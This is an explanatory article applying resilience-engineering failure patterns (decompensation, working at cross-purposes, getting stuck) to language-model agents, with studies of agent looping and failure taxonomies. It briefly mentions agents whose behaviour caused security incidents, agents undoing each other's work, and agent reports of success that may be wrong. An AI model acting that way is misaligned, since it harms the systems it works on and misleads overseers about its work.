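# Decompensation, Working at Cross-Purposes and Getting Stuck as Failure Patterns in AI Agents

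## What are the three basic ways in which adaptive systems fail?

Decompensation, working at cross-purposes and getting stuck are three patterns of failure in adaptive systems, which adjust their behaviour as conditions change. The safety researcher David Woods and his colleague Matthieu Branlat described them in 2011 in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, a chapter of a guidebook on resilience engineering, with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management. A system decompensates when problems grow faster than it can respond, until it can no longer cope. Its parts work at cross-purposes when each does its own job well but harms the others or the whole by doing so. It gets stuck when it keeps doing what used to work after conditions have changed. The chapter predates AI agents built on large language models, but its terms look useful for describing them, because such agents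 sometimes repeat commands that have already failed, stick to plans that have stopped working and overwrite each other's files.

Resilience engineering is the branch of safety science that studies how complex systems cope with surprise, and how they gain or lose that ability. Its researchers have worked in aviation, anaesthesia, space mission control, power plants and, more recently, large software services. In lecture slides, Woods (2019) argues that systems fail because they are brittle, and rejects the older habit of looking for the part that broke or the person who made a mistake. In his view, people mostly hold systems together by supplying extra capacity that nobody has planned for and few notice.

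### Adaptive capacity and its limits

Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses "resilience" to mean the opposite of brittleness, rather than the everyday sense of bouncing back after a blow. A brittle system performs well up to some limit, then collapses quickly once events push it past that limit. Its performance on ordinary days doesn't show how it will behave at that limit. Because so many fields already used "resilience" in their own ways, Woods coined the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch when a surprise challenges its limits.

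The explanation relies mainly on four further terms. Adaptive capacity is a system's potential to change what it does when conditions change. It has to exist before it is needed, so a hospital that starts training nurses on the night of a train crash lacks the adaptive capacity to handle that crash. Because resources are finite, adaptive capacity generates only a bounded range of behaviour. Capacity for manoeuvre is the part of that range that a unit still holds in reserve. Saturation is the point at which the reserve is gone and demands keep coming. Woods defines the risk of saturation as the inverse of the remaining capacity for manoeuvre, so the risk rises as the reserve shrinks.

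An intensive care unit with every bed occupied, for example, may still have capacity for manoeuvre. Its staff usually know which patients could move to an ordinary ward within the hour if someone sicker arrived, and they call these patients "bumpable". A full unit has run out of capacity for manoeuvre only when none of its patients are bumpable, which a count of occupied beds would not show.

Pursuing efficiency tends to reduce this reserve. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle observed that systems tuned to withstand the disturbances their designers expected can become fragile to those they did not expect. They called this "robust yet fragile", and Woods builds on the phrase. He asks why systems do not fail more often if the pursuit of optimal performance makes them brittle. He answers that people keep catching small troubles before they grow, and do it so fluently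 that others do not notice how difficult the work is. Managers then mistake the reserve for slack and cut it.

### Decompensation

The term "decompensation" comes from medicine. When a heart weakens, the body compensates. The pulse quickens, the kidneys retain fluid and the heart muscle thickens. Blood flow stays close to normal, so the patient may notice little for months or years. But these adjustments use up the body's reserve, and some of them strain the heart further. When a modest extra load arrives, such as a chest infection, the body has no reserve left to handle it, and a patient who seemed stable becomes critically ill within days or hours.

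Decompensation also occurs in aviation, for example when ice collects unevenly on an aircraft's wings and one wing starts to lose lift. The autopilot keeps the aircraft level by deflecting the controls more and more, so the flight looks normal to the pilots. Eventually the autopilot reaches the limit of its control authority and disengages, and the pilots take over an aircraft already close to loss of control, with little idea why. Woods lists such accidents under "strong silent automation", meaning that the automatic system was strong enough to hide the problem and did not show how much it was compensating.

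Decompensation has two phases. In the first, successful compensation masks a growing disturbance. In the second, the compensation fails and performance falls steeply. An observer who watches only the results sees nothing wrong in the first phase, even as the effort needed to keep them normal rises relative to the effort still available. In a resting patient, for example, a heart rate of 110 is a warning sign even if blood pressure is normal.

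Woods and Branlat distinguish two ways a system can decompensate. First, it may fall behind the pace of events, so that responses that were sound when chosen come after the situation has changed. Problems also cascade, with one setting off the next before the first is resolved, so the backlog grows. Second, the system may fail to switch to a different way of working. An emergency department that receives sixty casualties at once cannot cope by running its usual routine faster. It has to stop admitting routine cases, call in staff and treat people in corridors, and it must decide to do this while there is still time to carry it out.

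The remedy for decompensation is anticipation. Woods records a rule that firefighters learned from hard experience, that a commander who waits until the need is certain before asking for more crews has asked too late, because crews take time to arrive. Commanders therefore try to keep a tactical reserve of crews on the scene with no assignment. On most nights those crews are idle, and anyone who judged the operation by output per firefighter would want to put them to work.

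### Working at cross-purposes

When units work at cross-purposes, the system can fail even if every unit has enough capacity, because their efforts combine badly. The classic example is the tragedy of the commons, in which herders share a pasture. Each herder gains by adding one more animal, but that leaves less grass for every herd. If all the herders act on this individually sensible reasoning, they ruin the pasture they depend on. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work resilience engineers often use, showed that this outcome is avoidable. Many real communities have managed fisheries and irrigation water for generations by agreeing on rules and monitoring one another's use.

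Groups can work at cross-purposes with their peers or with those above or below them in a hierarchy. For example, two hose crews that attack a fire from opposite sides drive heat and steam towards each other. Woods gives another example from the same line of research, in which crews cut off an escape route or a protected area that another crew relies on. In a hierarchy, headquarters can set targets that make sense for the whole organisation but that the people doing the work can meet only by neglecting something else headquarters holds them responsible for. Woods and Branlat call this a double bind.

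Other sub-patterns concern information. Work may fragment into roles so that each group sees only its own part, or a group may change something and miss the side effects on its neighbours. The sub-pattern most relevant to fast-moving work is a failure to resynchronise. Suppose that three teams start the morning with a common plan and something unexpected happens at ten. Each team adapts reasonably, but by noon the three have different ideas of what the plan now is, and they diverge further with every step unless they stop to compare. The paired remedy, synchronisation, requires teams to keep renewing their agreement as they work, because the disruption has broken the plan they started with. This leaves them less time for the work itself.

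### Getting stuck in outdated behaviour

In the third archetype, an organisation relies too heavily on its past success and keeps using a strategy that once worked after the world has changed. Woods uses NASA as his example. Under a policy of "faster, better, cheaper", it ran increasingly brittle projects through the 1990s, lost three space exploration missions in 1999, and lost the space shuttle *Columbia* and its crew in 2003. Foam from the shuttle's fuel tank had struck the orbiter on earlier flights, but those flights returned safely, and managers gradually came to treat foam as a maintenance matter. Each safe return seemed to support that view, even though the foam strikes showed that the hazard remained.

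Woods and Branlat count several habits of thought as ways of getting stuck. People oversimplify a situation so that it fits the response they already have. They fail to revise an assessment as new evidence comes in, or they revise the assessment but not the plan. They discount discrepant evidence by explaining it away as a faulty sensor or a one-off. Organisations fail to learn from accidents elsewhere because they focus on how the other plant differs from their own, which the literature calls "distancing through differencing". Automation gets stuck in a cruder way, by correctly carrying out its instructions in a situation they weren't written for.

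The remedy is continued learning, and Woods adds that it must be proactive, meaning that people should update their model of the situation before a failure forces them to. This is hard because a discrepant reading often does come from a faulty sensor, and an organisation that re-examined its assumptions at every anomaly would get no work done. The theory gives no threshold for when to re-examine them, but it implies that after a long run of success, people should be less confident that anyone has checked the assumptions recently.

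Getting stuck and decompensating can look alike from outside, because in both cases the system keeps doing the same things while the situation gets worse. A decompensating system has used up its responses, whereas a stuck one has others available but does not use them. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know what options the system had at the time, which a record of its actions will not always show.

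### An apartment fire

One incident in the chapter shows all three patterns. A fire is burning in a first-floor apartment, and the companies that arrive follow their standard procedure. One ladder company (the crew that forces doors and searches for victims) begins to break into the burning apartment. A second goes to search the floor above, which firefighters know is dangerous because heat and smoke rise towards it. Traffic keeps the engine companies, which supply the water, from placing their vehicles where they want them, and they take longer than usual to stretch the hoses. No water reaches the fire, and conditions inside get worse.

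The incident commander now sends an "all hands" signal to bring additional companies. At almost the same moment, the crew on the upper floor radios an urgent message. The commander tries to learn what is wrong, but he has no uncommitted company to send. Less than a minute later, a backdraught explosion occurs, in which hot gases starved of oxygen ignite when air reaches them. Flames and intense heat fill the staircase, which was the upper crew's way out. The crew has not managed to get into the second-floor apartment, so it has no room to shelter in.

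Decompensation is the easiest of the three to see. The fire grew faster than the response to it, and the commander had no reserve left when the urgent call came. Help was coming, but the crew needed it within seconds and it was still minutes away.

The cross-purposes are less obvious because nobody did a job badly. Ladder companies are supposed to force entry and search above the fire, but they do so expecting water to follow soon. Without water, entering the burning apartment can feed air to the fire, and the search puts people directly above it. The engine crews' delay made the ladder crews' usual actions more dangerous, and the companies did not resynchronise their work to account for it.

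They were also stuck, at least for those few minutes. The standard procedure had worked at many earlier fires, where the hoses were ready on time. At this fire, they kept following it despite evidence that the hoses were not ready.

The three patterns overlap in this incident. Failure to adapt the plan kept the companies at cross-purposes, and the crews' continued commitment to it left the commander without a reserve. An explanation could start from any of the three. The incident shows that an investigator cannot always assign a failure to a single pattern. But it is only one incident, which the authors chose to illustrate their scheme, so it cannot show how common such combinations are or whether the list of patterns is complete.

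### Maladaptive from whose point of view?

Woods and Branlat caution that, in all three patterns, behaviour is adaptive or maladaptive only relative to a stated perspective. The second ladder company's climb was right from the standpoint of anyone trapped upstairs. It looks different to the commander, who has to keep all his crews alive, and different again to an investigator who knows about the explosion. Similarly, the herder with one more cow does well this season, while the village does badly over ten years. The judgement depends on the time span, the scope and whose goals count.

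This caveat keeps "maladaptive" from becoming a word for anything that ended badly, which would reduce the analysis to hindsight. An analyst who claims that a team worked at cross-purposes must name one perspective from which the behaviour served a goal and another from which it did harm. If the behaviour did not make sense from any perspective, it was an ordinary mistake and the pattern does not apply. Woods and Branlat therefore treat the ability to contrast diverse perspectives as a requirement for understanding these failures.

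### The theory of graceful extensibility

The three patterns were regularities from field studies that Woods later sought to explain. In 2018, seven years after the chapter, he published the theory that now includes them.

The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that change continues. Woods uses these assumptions to draw up ten statements, which he calls proto-theorems. They have the form of theorems ("all units have limits, therefore...") but no formal proofs. They describe the "unit of adaptive behaviour", which may be a cell, a person, a team or a company, and is always part of a network of other such units. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) restates all ten in Woods's three groups.

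The first group of statements covers the risk that a single unit becomes saturated. Every unit has limits on what it can do (statement 1), and events will fall outside those limits (statement 2). Every unit therefore needs a way to extend its capacity when demands threaten to exhaust its ordinary range (statement 3). As capacity for manoeuvre declines, staying in control takes more effort. In decompensation, which falls under statement 3, a unit exhausts its capacity because challenges grow faster than it can decide on and deploy responses.

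The second group of statements deals with networks. No unit can manage its risk of saturation alone, so units have to coordinate (4). Neighbours can extend or constrict each other's capacity (5). As units pursue their own goals, they put pressure on one another, which shifts the trade-offs each faces (6). Under the fifth statement, working at cross-purposes means that one unit protects its own capacity for manoeuvre in a way that reduces a neighbour's, which is more exact than the older description. The fifth statement also covers a unit that notices its neighbour is straining and steps in before the neighbour saturates.

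The last group concerns constraints that apply to every unit. Performance near saturation is different in kind from performance far from it, so a unit needs both a base capacity for ordinary work and an extended capacity for surprises, and the two compete for resources (7). Every unit has a local position in the network, and no position is best (8). Any point of view reveals some things and hides others, and people can overcome this limit only by shifting between several views (9). Finally, a unit's model of its own and other units' capacity is always somewhat wrong, and correcting it takes continual effort (10). A unit gets stuck when that effort stops. Its model becomes outdated, and it tends to underestimate the demands and overestimate its own capacity.

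| Pattern | Place in the 2018 theory | Paired remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Decompensation | Statement 3: units must be able to extend their capacity | Anticipation |
| Working at cross-purposes | Statement 5: neighbours extend or constrict each other's capacity | Synchronisation across units, roles and levels |
| Getting stuck | Statement 10: models of capacity drift away from the facts | Continued, proactive learning |

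Moerman and colleagues also tested the theory against the case of the V250, a high-speed train meant to link Amsterdam and Brussels. It entered service on 9 December 2012 after years of delay. The operators withdrew every train on 17 January 2013, after one had lost a base plate to ice and others kept breaking down. The researchers split the ten statements into 24 sub-patterns and compared each with the documentary record, which included a parliamentary inquiry.

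All three failure patterns occurred. New problems arose faster than the people responsible found and applied solutions. The manufacturer did not share everything it knew about defects, and the parties had not aligned their fallback plans. The Dutch government pressed the railway for high returns as its shareholder while demanding great punctuality as its customer, which is close to a textbook double bind. As the failures continued, the organisations put less effort into finding alternatives, and workarounds hid faults that later came back.

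Moerman and colleagues matched 21 of the 24 sub-patterns, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. They picked a case they already knew to be a failure of adaptation, compared it with no rival theory, and had one researcher do all the coding, limits that they largely acknowledge. Some of the matches are also generous. They count the sub-pattern on managing the risk of saturation as observed, yet their own notes describe what they found as traditional risk management, which does not reflect saturation as the theory proposes it. The three misses matter more than their number suggests, because they concern the theory's central ideas about capacity for manoeuvre, the quantity that is supposed to explain the patterns of failure. Nobody in the case recognised this capacity, nobody treated risk as a function of how much of it remained, and the record did not support the distinction between base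 and extended capacity. The researchers attribute the first miss to the lack of any way to measure capacity for manoeuvre.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) asks how to design software agents that collaborate well when disruptions arise.

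The language model in an AI agent takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or run a command by itself, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, does that. At each step, the harness sends the model the task, a description of the available tools (such as a command line, file editor or web browser) and the history of the run so far. The model's output usually contains a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do something such as run a set of tests. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the history. These steps repeat until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit, such as one on the number of steps, time or cost. The full sequence of actions and observations in a run is called the trajectory.

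An agent repairing a program that fails its tests might list the files, read two of them, change a line, run the tests, get an error message, change another line and run the tests again. A small repair may take ten steps and a large one several hundred.

The model usually does not change during a run. Whatever the agent has found out about its situation is stored in the history, or in notes and files it has written. If a command fails at step 12, the failure can affect step 13 only because the next input includes a record of it.

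That record cannot grow forever, because every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When a run approaches the limit, many harnesses use context compression, which replaces the earlier history with a summary, often written by the same model. The summary may keep the goal and the list of changed files but lose the exact wording of an error, or the fact that a particular repair had already failed. When several agents work on one set of files, each normally has its own history and learns what the others have found only through a message, the files, or a harness that passes it on.

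## When does an AI agent's failure count as one of these patterns?

Someone looking for decompensation, working at cross-purposes or getting stuck can see them in almost any long run that ends badly, so the labels are useful only if they exclude some failures. The table below adapts Woods and Branlat's definitions to AI agents, as conditions that a reader can check against an agent's log, meaning the trajectory plus whatever the harness recorded about time, cost and errors. To count as one of these patterns, a failure must meet every condition in that pattern's row. The examples are hypothetical.

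| Pattern | What the log has to show | Agent example that passes | Ordinary error that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompensation | A disturbance grows, a response keeps the results normal, and performance collapses when that response runs out | An agent imports customer records, and more of them arrive damaged in each batch. It mends them all until one batch needs more steps than the harness allows | An agent's password expires at step 90 and every later call fails |
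| Working at cross-purposes | At least two units each succeed by their own measure, and this harms one of them or the shared goal | One agent shuts down servers to save money while another starts servers to keep a website fast | One agent gives another the wrong file name |
| Getting stuck | Behaviour worked earlier, the situation changed, and the agent had evidence of the change but did not use it | An install command works twelve times. The project then changes to a different installer, an error message gives the new command, and the agent keeps using the old one | An agent misspells a setting in its first tool call and repeats the misspelling |

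### Applying the tests

When diagnosing decompensation, people most easily forget to check whether the agent's response to the trouble was hiding it. Suppose the import agent needs 3 extra steps to fix the first batch, then 7, 15, 31 and 63, and the harness allows 50 extra steps per batch. The first four batches succeed and the fifth fails. Anyone who looked only at finished batches would have seen no warning, even though the number of extra steps roughly doubled each time. Rerunning the job with a higher limit is a good way to check the diagnosis. With 100 extra steps allowed, the fifth batch succeeds but the sixth, which needs 127, fails, so more capacity delays the collapse. A higher limit wouldn't help the agent with the expired password, because it never ran short of steps.

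*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes a way to measure where such a limit lies for agents that control a robot or a simulated body. It treats graceful extensibility as a curve, *M*<sub>*f*</sub>(λ), which gives the system's operational margin on a family of tasks *f* under stress of severity λ. The "stress capacity" λ<sub>*f*</sub>\* is the highest stress at which the system still performs acceptably. An engineer who knows this limit and the current stress can estimate the distance between them, which is a step towards the measure of capacity for manoeuvre that Moerman and colleagues found missing. But the measure is narrower than Woods's idea of graceful extensibility, which also covers a unit's ability to find new responses near its limit.

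To classify a failure as working at cross-purposes, the analyst has to state each unit's goal and check that the unit met it. This is easier with agents than with fire crews, because an agent's instructions usually give its goal in writing. The analyst can't rely on an agent's own report of success, which may be wrong. The wrong file name doesn't count as working at cross-purposes, because the agent that supplied it did its own job badly.

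Vaccaro (2026), in *well behaved agents trigger disaster*, writes about outages in which several agents' decisions are each correct but combine badly. He claims that "agentic outages" happen because the agents worked as intended. This is too strong as a general rule, because an agent can also cause an outage by deleting the wrong database. Vaccaro runs Cisco's platform and assurance business, so he has a commercial interest in his remedy of making interactions between agents more visible.

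Getting stuck has the strictest test, because the behaviour must have worked before. An agent that misspells a setting fifty times looks stuck if we only count repeated actions, but it fails this test if the misspelling never worked. It is safer to require an earlier success in the log, because almost any repeated action would pass if a possible success in training were enough. The model may, for example, have learned the misspelling from an older version of the tool where it was correct, but that is a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

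### Choosing the unit

The result of each of these tests can depend on whether an analyst applies it to the model alone, the model with its harness, a group of agents, or the agents together with the people who supervise them.

Suppose two coding agents work on the same project every night. One converts shared settings files to a new format. The other has to keep the project's tests passing, and whenever a converted file breaks a test, it changes the file back. The first agent converts more files each night than the night before, so the second needs more steps to finish. On the first four mornings, the supervisor sees all the tests pass. On the fifth night, the second agent reaches its step limit halfway through its work, and in the morning the project doesn't run.

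The model behind the second agent did nothing obviously wrong, because it responded to each failing test with a sensible repair. The second agent, including its harness and step limit, decompensated. The two agents together worked at cross-purposes, because each followed its instructions and undid the other's work. If the unit includes the supervisor, the arrangement got stuck, because a glance at the test results was no longer enough after the new format arrived, and nobody read the growing record of repairs.

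All four descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different remedies. Raising the step limit, the obvious remedy for decompensation, would here let the agents undo each other's work for a few more nights. An analyst should therefore specify which unit is being described before choosing a label. A sensible choice is the smallest unit that contains whatever needs to change, in this case the pair of agents or the supervisor who gave them conflicting tasks.

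The line between model and harness matters most when an agent seems stuck. Suppose the install command from the table stops working at step 40, and an error message gives the new one. At step 60 the harness compresses the history into a summary that leaves out the error. At step 65 the model produces the old command again. The model with its harness was stuck, because the harness still had the error in its log, but the model alone was not, because the error was no longer in its input. A developer who blamed the model would try to fix the wrong component. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports about language-model agents, calls for better ways to locate and reproduce faults at this boundary.

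*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run that is hard to classify for similar reasons. A web-browsing agent was working under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents and tracks their progress. At step 4 the browsing agent retrieved a page of search results but did not extract the information it needed. By steps 11 and 15 it was repeatedly clicking on the same page and getting the same view. The system recorded that it was in a loop, and the orchestrator sent refined instructions, but the clicking continued. A content filter then blocked one of the orchestrator's requests, and the run ended.

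The browsing agent had evidence that its clicks achieved nothing, but nothing in the account suggests the clicks had ever worked, so the agent meets only part of the test for getting stuck. The browsing agent and the orchestrator together look less stuck, because the orchestrator responded to the loop, though without success. If the content filter is also counted as part of the system, the immediate cause of the halt fits none of the three patterns. The annotators who first labelled this run placed the mistake at step 4, but Bi and colleagues think the later loop did more to prevent success.

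### What Woods says about AI agents

Woods discussed AI agents in a December 2025 talk. The slides don't name the three patterns, but they discuss many of the same problems. He repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about "literal-minded" machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Such a machine can do harm by acting correctly on a wrong model. This is broader than getting stuck, because the model may have been wrong from the start. Woods expects the harm to grow as people delegate more authority to more capable software.

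His second concern is miscoordination. Modern systems consist of many parts in many layers, so he sees all their challenges as problems of coordination and synchronisation. He cites the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 as an example of a breakdown in one layer taking down critical services that seem unrelated to it. He does not attribute that outage to AI agents. To reduce miscoordination, he wants developers to test how well agents work together when an event disrupts a task, and whether they can resume the task despite lingering effects. He also proposes diagrams that show people what a set of software agents will do next.

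Woods concludes from his theory that agents at every scale should adapt as they approach saturation, while they still have capacity for manoeuvre. For the import agent, that would mean asking for help at the third or fourth batch, when results were still normal but the number of extra steps was climbing. Woods cites demonstrations of this principle in flight-deck automation and networks of critical digital services.

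The talk offers little direct evidence about language-model agents. Its numbered findings come from a reanalysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Engineers specify an autopilot's responses in advance, but a language model can produce a response that nobody wrote for the situation. Some agent developers would say this flexibility is the reason to use agents. It is an open question whether lessons from autopilots apply to language models.

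### Are language-model agents literal-minded?

*DUCTILE* (2026) presents a case against the label. In aerospace engineering, automated analysis often breaks when a software update or a revised requirement changes the form of the input data. DUCTILE places a language-model agent between the engineers and their verified analysis tools. The agent adapts the workflow to the new input, and the tools still do the calculations. The paper reports that agents handled variation that breaks traditional automation. *Agency is the New Resilience*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, argues more generally that agents create a flexible kind of resilience because they can react to unexpected conditions.

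These are good reasons to doubt that an agent is literal-minded in the way an autopilot is. A language model can easily interpret an unfamiliar column heading that may stop a fixed script. But Wiener's warning also covers larger mismatches, such as well-formed data about the wrong aircraft, and an agent that handles new headings well may still miss those. An agent's corrections can also hide how close it is to its limit. If the input gets worse every week and the agent keeps correcting it, the engineers may see only good results, as in the first phase of decompensation.

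People may also misread an agent's behaviour if they interpret it by comparing it with their own. In the blog post *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein discusses an OpenAI talk about agents whose behaviour led to security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. His main lesson was that agents can perform complex cognitive tasks and still act in ways that no human would have expected. The three patterns came largely from studies of people, and an analyst who fills gaps in a log by imagining what a person would have been thinking may choose the wrong label. The conditions in the table reduce this risk because an analyst can check them without knowing why the agent acted.

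Some studies of resilience in language models don't test Woods's idea. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compares groups of humans with groups of language models and defines cooperative resilience as the ability to sustain collective welfare under disruption. A group in the first phase of decompensation could score well by that measure, since its results are still good.

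### Failure lists built from agent logs

Other researchers have started from the logs and sorted the failures they found. The best-known result is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it by analysing 150 trajectories with expert human annotators, and their full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated trajectories from seven multi-agent frameworks. MAST groups 14 failure modes into three categories, which cover faults in the system's design or specification, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work.

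The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and equals (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*), where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed rate of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the labels, a kappa of 0.88 means the annotators agreed on 94% of them. Cemri and colleagues refined the taxonomy through repeated rounds of these checks, so people who weren't involved might agree less often. A high kappa also shows only that people apply the labels consistently, which doesn't establish that the labels identify causes.

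Bi and colleagues use a list of ten failure modes, which they based on their own analysis of failed runs and on earlier taxonomies, including MAST. They group the modes by where the failure appears:

- Reasoning failures are wrong context, insufficient context, overlooked context and failure to follow instructions.
- Control-flow failures are stopping too early, continuing after the task is complete and repeating steps without justification.
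- Action failures are actions that contradict the agent's reasoning, incorrect tool calls and errors while a tool is running.

To test diagnosis, they built a dataset of 303 failed runs by injecting faults into successful ones and checking every altered run by hand. They give no figure for agreement between annotators. They also spread the faults roughly evenly across the ten modes, so the dataset cannot show which failures are common. Their diagnostic tool, AgentScope, converts a log into a graph of steps and uses a language model to check for each failure mode separately. Its best score for naming the type of failure was 45.87%, using GPT-5.1. The same model scored 18.15% when it judged the whole log at once, though OpenAI has since released newer models. The three patterns are unlikely to be easier to diagnose automatically, because they require evidence from longer stretches of the log.

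Getting stuck has the closest matches in these lists. AgentScope reports a loop when a group of consecutive steps repeats the previous group of the same length without observable progress. This detects repetition but does not establish whether the action ever worked. The distinction between overlooked and insufficient context is also useful, because an agent that overlooks information in its history may be stuck, but one that never received the information cannot meet the test.

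The closest match for cross-purposes is MAST's category of misalignment between agents, but the match is only partial because agents can also be misaligned when one of them does its job badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. This counts as cross-purposes only if the critics met their own goal by criticising. The same paper describes a chain of agents in which the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking that earlier evidence had substance. In MAST, this falls under inadequate checking, and it fits none of the three patterns.

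Many other categories of failure also fall outside these patterns, including incorrect tool calls, stopping too early, actions that contradict the agent's reasoning and most failures of verification. An agent can make any of these mistakes once, in a stable situation, with plenty of capacity left and no other agent involved. Sometimes such a mistake is part of a larger pattern, and its label then depends on its role in that pattern. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies errors by role in this way. A group's repeated changes of answer can count as a failure to reach a stable agreement. They can also count as a failure of recovery if the agents had the correct answer and later discussion drew them away from it. The paper also allows several errors in one run, since a failed debate often has more than one cause.

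Neither MAST nor Bi and colleagues' list has a separate category for decompensation. Both classify errors, and there may be none during the first phase of decompensation. In the import agent's log, an annotator could label the fifth batch as an early stop but would have nothing to mark in the first four.

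## Why do agents repeat actions that have already failed?

Agents sometimes repeat a failed action because the record of the first attempt has dropped out of the model's input, so the model cannot tell that the agent has already tried it. But agents also repeat failed actions when the results are still in the input, which is harder to explain. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each case occurs and trained models to repeat failed actions less often.

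They define a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and returns the same observation. Let *a<sub>t</sub>* be the call at step *t* and *o<sub>t</sub>* the observation it returns. A function κ standardizes the spacing and argument order of each call. The step has the signature *x<sub>t</sub>* = (κ(*a<sub>t</sub>*), *o<sub>t</sub>*), and it is a looping action if *x<sub>t</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* for some earlier step *i*. A run with at least one looping action is a looping run, and the loop rate is the percentage of runs that loop. A repeated call that returns something new does not count, because an agent may have a good reason to run the tests again after changing the code.

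In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server from a given starting point, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. After some other work, the agent ran the same search twice more and got the same server both times, because it had not yet marked that server as visited. It did so later in the run. The run was productive overall but contained two looping actions.

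*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents from their trajectories, uses a narrower rule. It treats a run as a path through states of the environment. A cycle is one or more actions that end in the state where they began, so a single action that changes nothing counts. A loop is a cycle that immediately repeats the one before it, and the loop ratio is the share of all actions that are in loops. If an agent walks from room A to room B and back twice, only the second round trip is a loop. Two of the four actions are in that loop, so the ratio is 50%.

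In the server run, *TIDE*'s rule would count only the third search, because other work separated the first two. The detector in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, would count none of them, because it requires the same action to return the same observation four times in a row. Loop figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the rules match. All three rules also miss an agent that reuses a failed plan in different words. A loop also differs from a meltdown, because each repeated call can be coherent.

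### How often agents loop

Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into environments an agent explores through tool calls. Their main agent used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that newer ones have since overtaken, and had a limit of 30 rounds per task. The agent looped in 29.0% of runs when it kept its full history. The loop rate rose to 57.3% when the harness summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), and to 64.7% when the threshold was 2,048 tokens.

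Compression also raised the loop rates of two larger Qwen models, from 33.3% to 42.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 26.0% to 38.5% for Qwen3-32B. It made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which looped in 44.0% of runs with its full history and 43.7% with summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, looped in 21.3% of runs with its full history and 34.3% when the harness summarised at 1,400 tokens. Some of those runs were too short to trigger compression, and on the tasks that did trigger it, the rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. Commercial agents usually let the history grow much longer before compressing it, so these rates are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in everyday use.

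*TIDE* covers 17 models in five environments, most of them games and puzzles. Mistral-7B-Instruct had the highest rate, spending 63.3% of its actions on loops in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never exceeded 0.2% in any environment. These near-zero figures are compatible with the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Chen and colleagues' rule counts a whole run as looping if it contains a single repeated call, which barely changes the share of actions spent on loops.

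The framework paper concludes that larger models consistently loop less than smaller ones in the same family. But in its FrozenLake results, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had a loop ratio of 37.7%, against 32.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

### Why looping runs fail more often

Chen and colleagues found that looping runs failed more often than loop-free runs for all six Qwen and Gemini models they compared. Under compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of its loop-free runs. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85% and 68%.

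Comparing looping runs with loop-free ones cannot show whether loops cause the gap between them. Loops could cause failures by using up rounds, since Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 6.5 looping actions on average, a large share of a 30-round budget. But the gap could also arise if loops did no harm. Hard tasks take longer, and longer runs offer more chances to repeat something. In Qwen3-8B's compressed runs, 4.1% of the first five steps were looping actions, compared with 42.8% of steps 15 to 19 in the runs that lasted that long. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also loop and fail because of that misunderstanding.

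### When the record is missing

The clearest evidence about causes comes from an experiment that deleted part of the agent's history. Chen and colleagues took 300 points in CodeGym runs where Qwen3-8B was about to choose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the most recent completed call and its result and one without them, and sampled the model's next action eight times from each. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and 48.8% when it was deleted.

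The two versions differed only in the record, so the record caused this result. This also explains much of the effect of compression, because a summary may leave out that the agent has already made a call. Without that information, there is as much reason to make the call as there was the first time.

The exact wording of the record matters little. At 150 points where agents had looped, the model repeated the looping action in 15.3% of samples when given the original record, 17.6% when given a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% when given no record. In a related test, a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it had no effect. The model made the call in 73.9% of samples with the note, compared with 73.7% before the agent had ever run it. This is sensible, since having planned a call doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid it.

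### When the model has the record but does not use it

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs even with its full history, so a missing record cannot explain those loops. Under compression, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still in the input word for word, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that the harness had summarised. Deleting records therefore adds to looping that already occurs with the full history.

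Agents may repeat failed actions partly because the earlier attempt is further back in their history. The model repeated a call in 4.9% of samples taken immediately after running it, but in 16.5% of samples taken at the point where it had actually looped, with more history in between. The record of the call was still there but had less influence. Chen and colleagues also found that the model gave the action that later broke the loop a higher probability than the looping action at only 49.6% of the points they tested, which is no better than chance.

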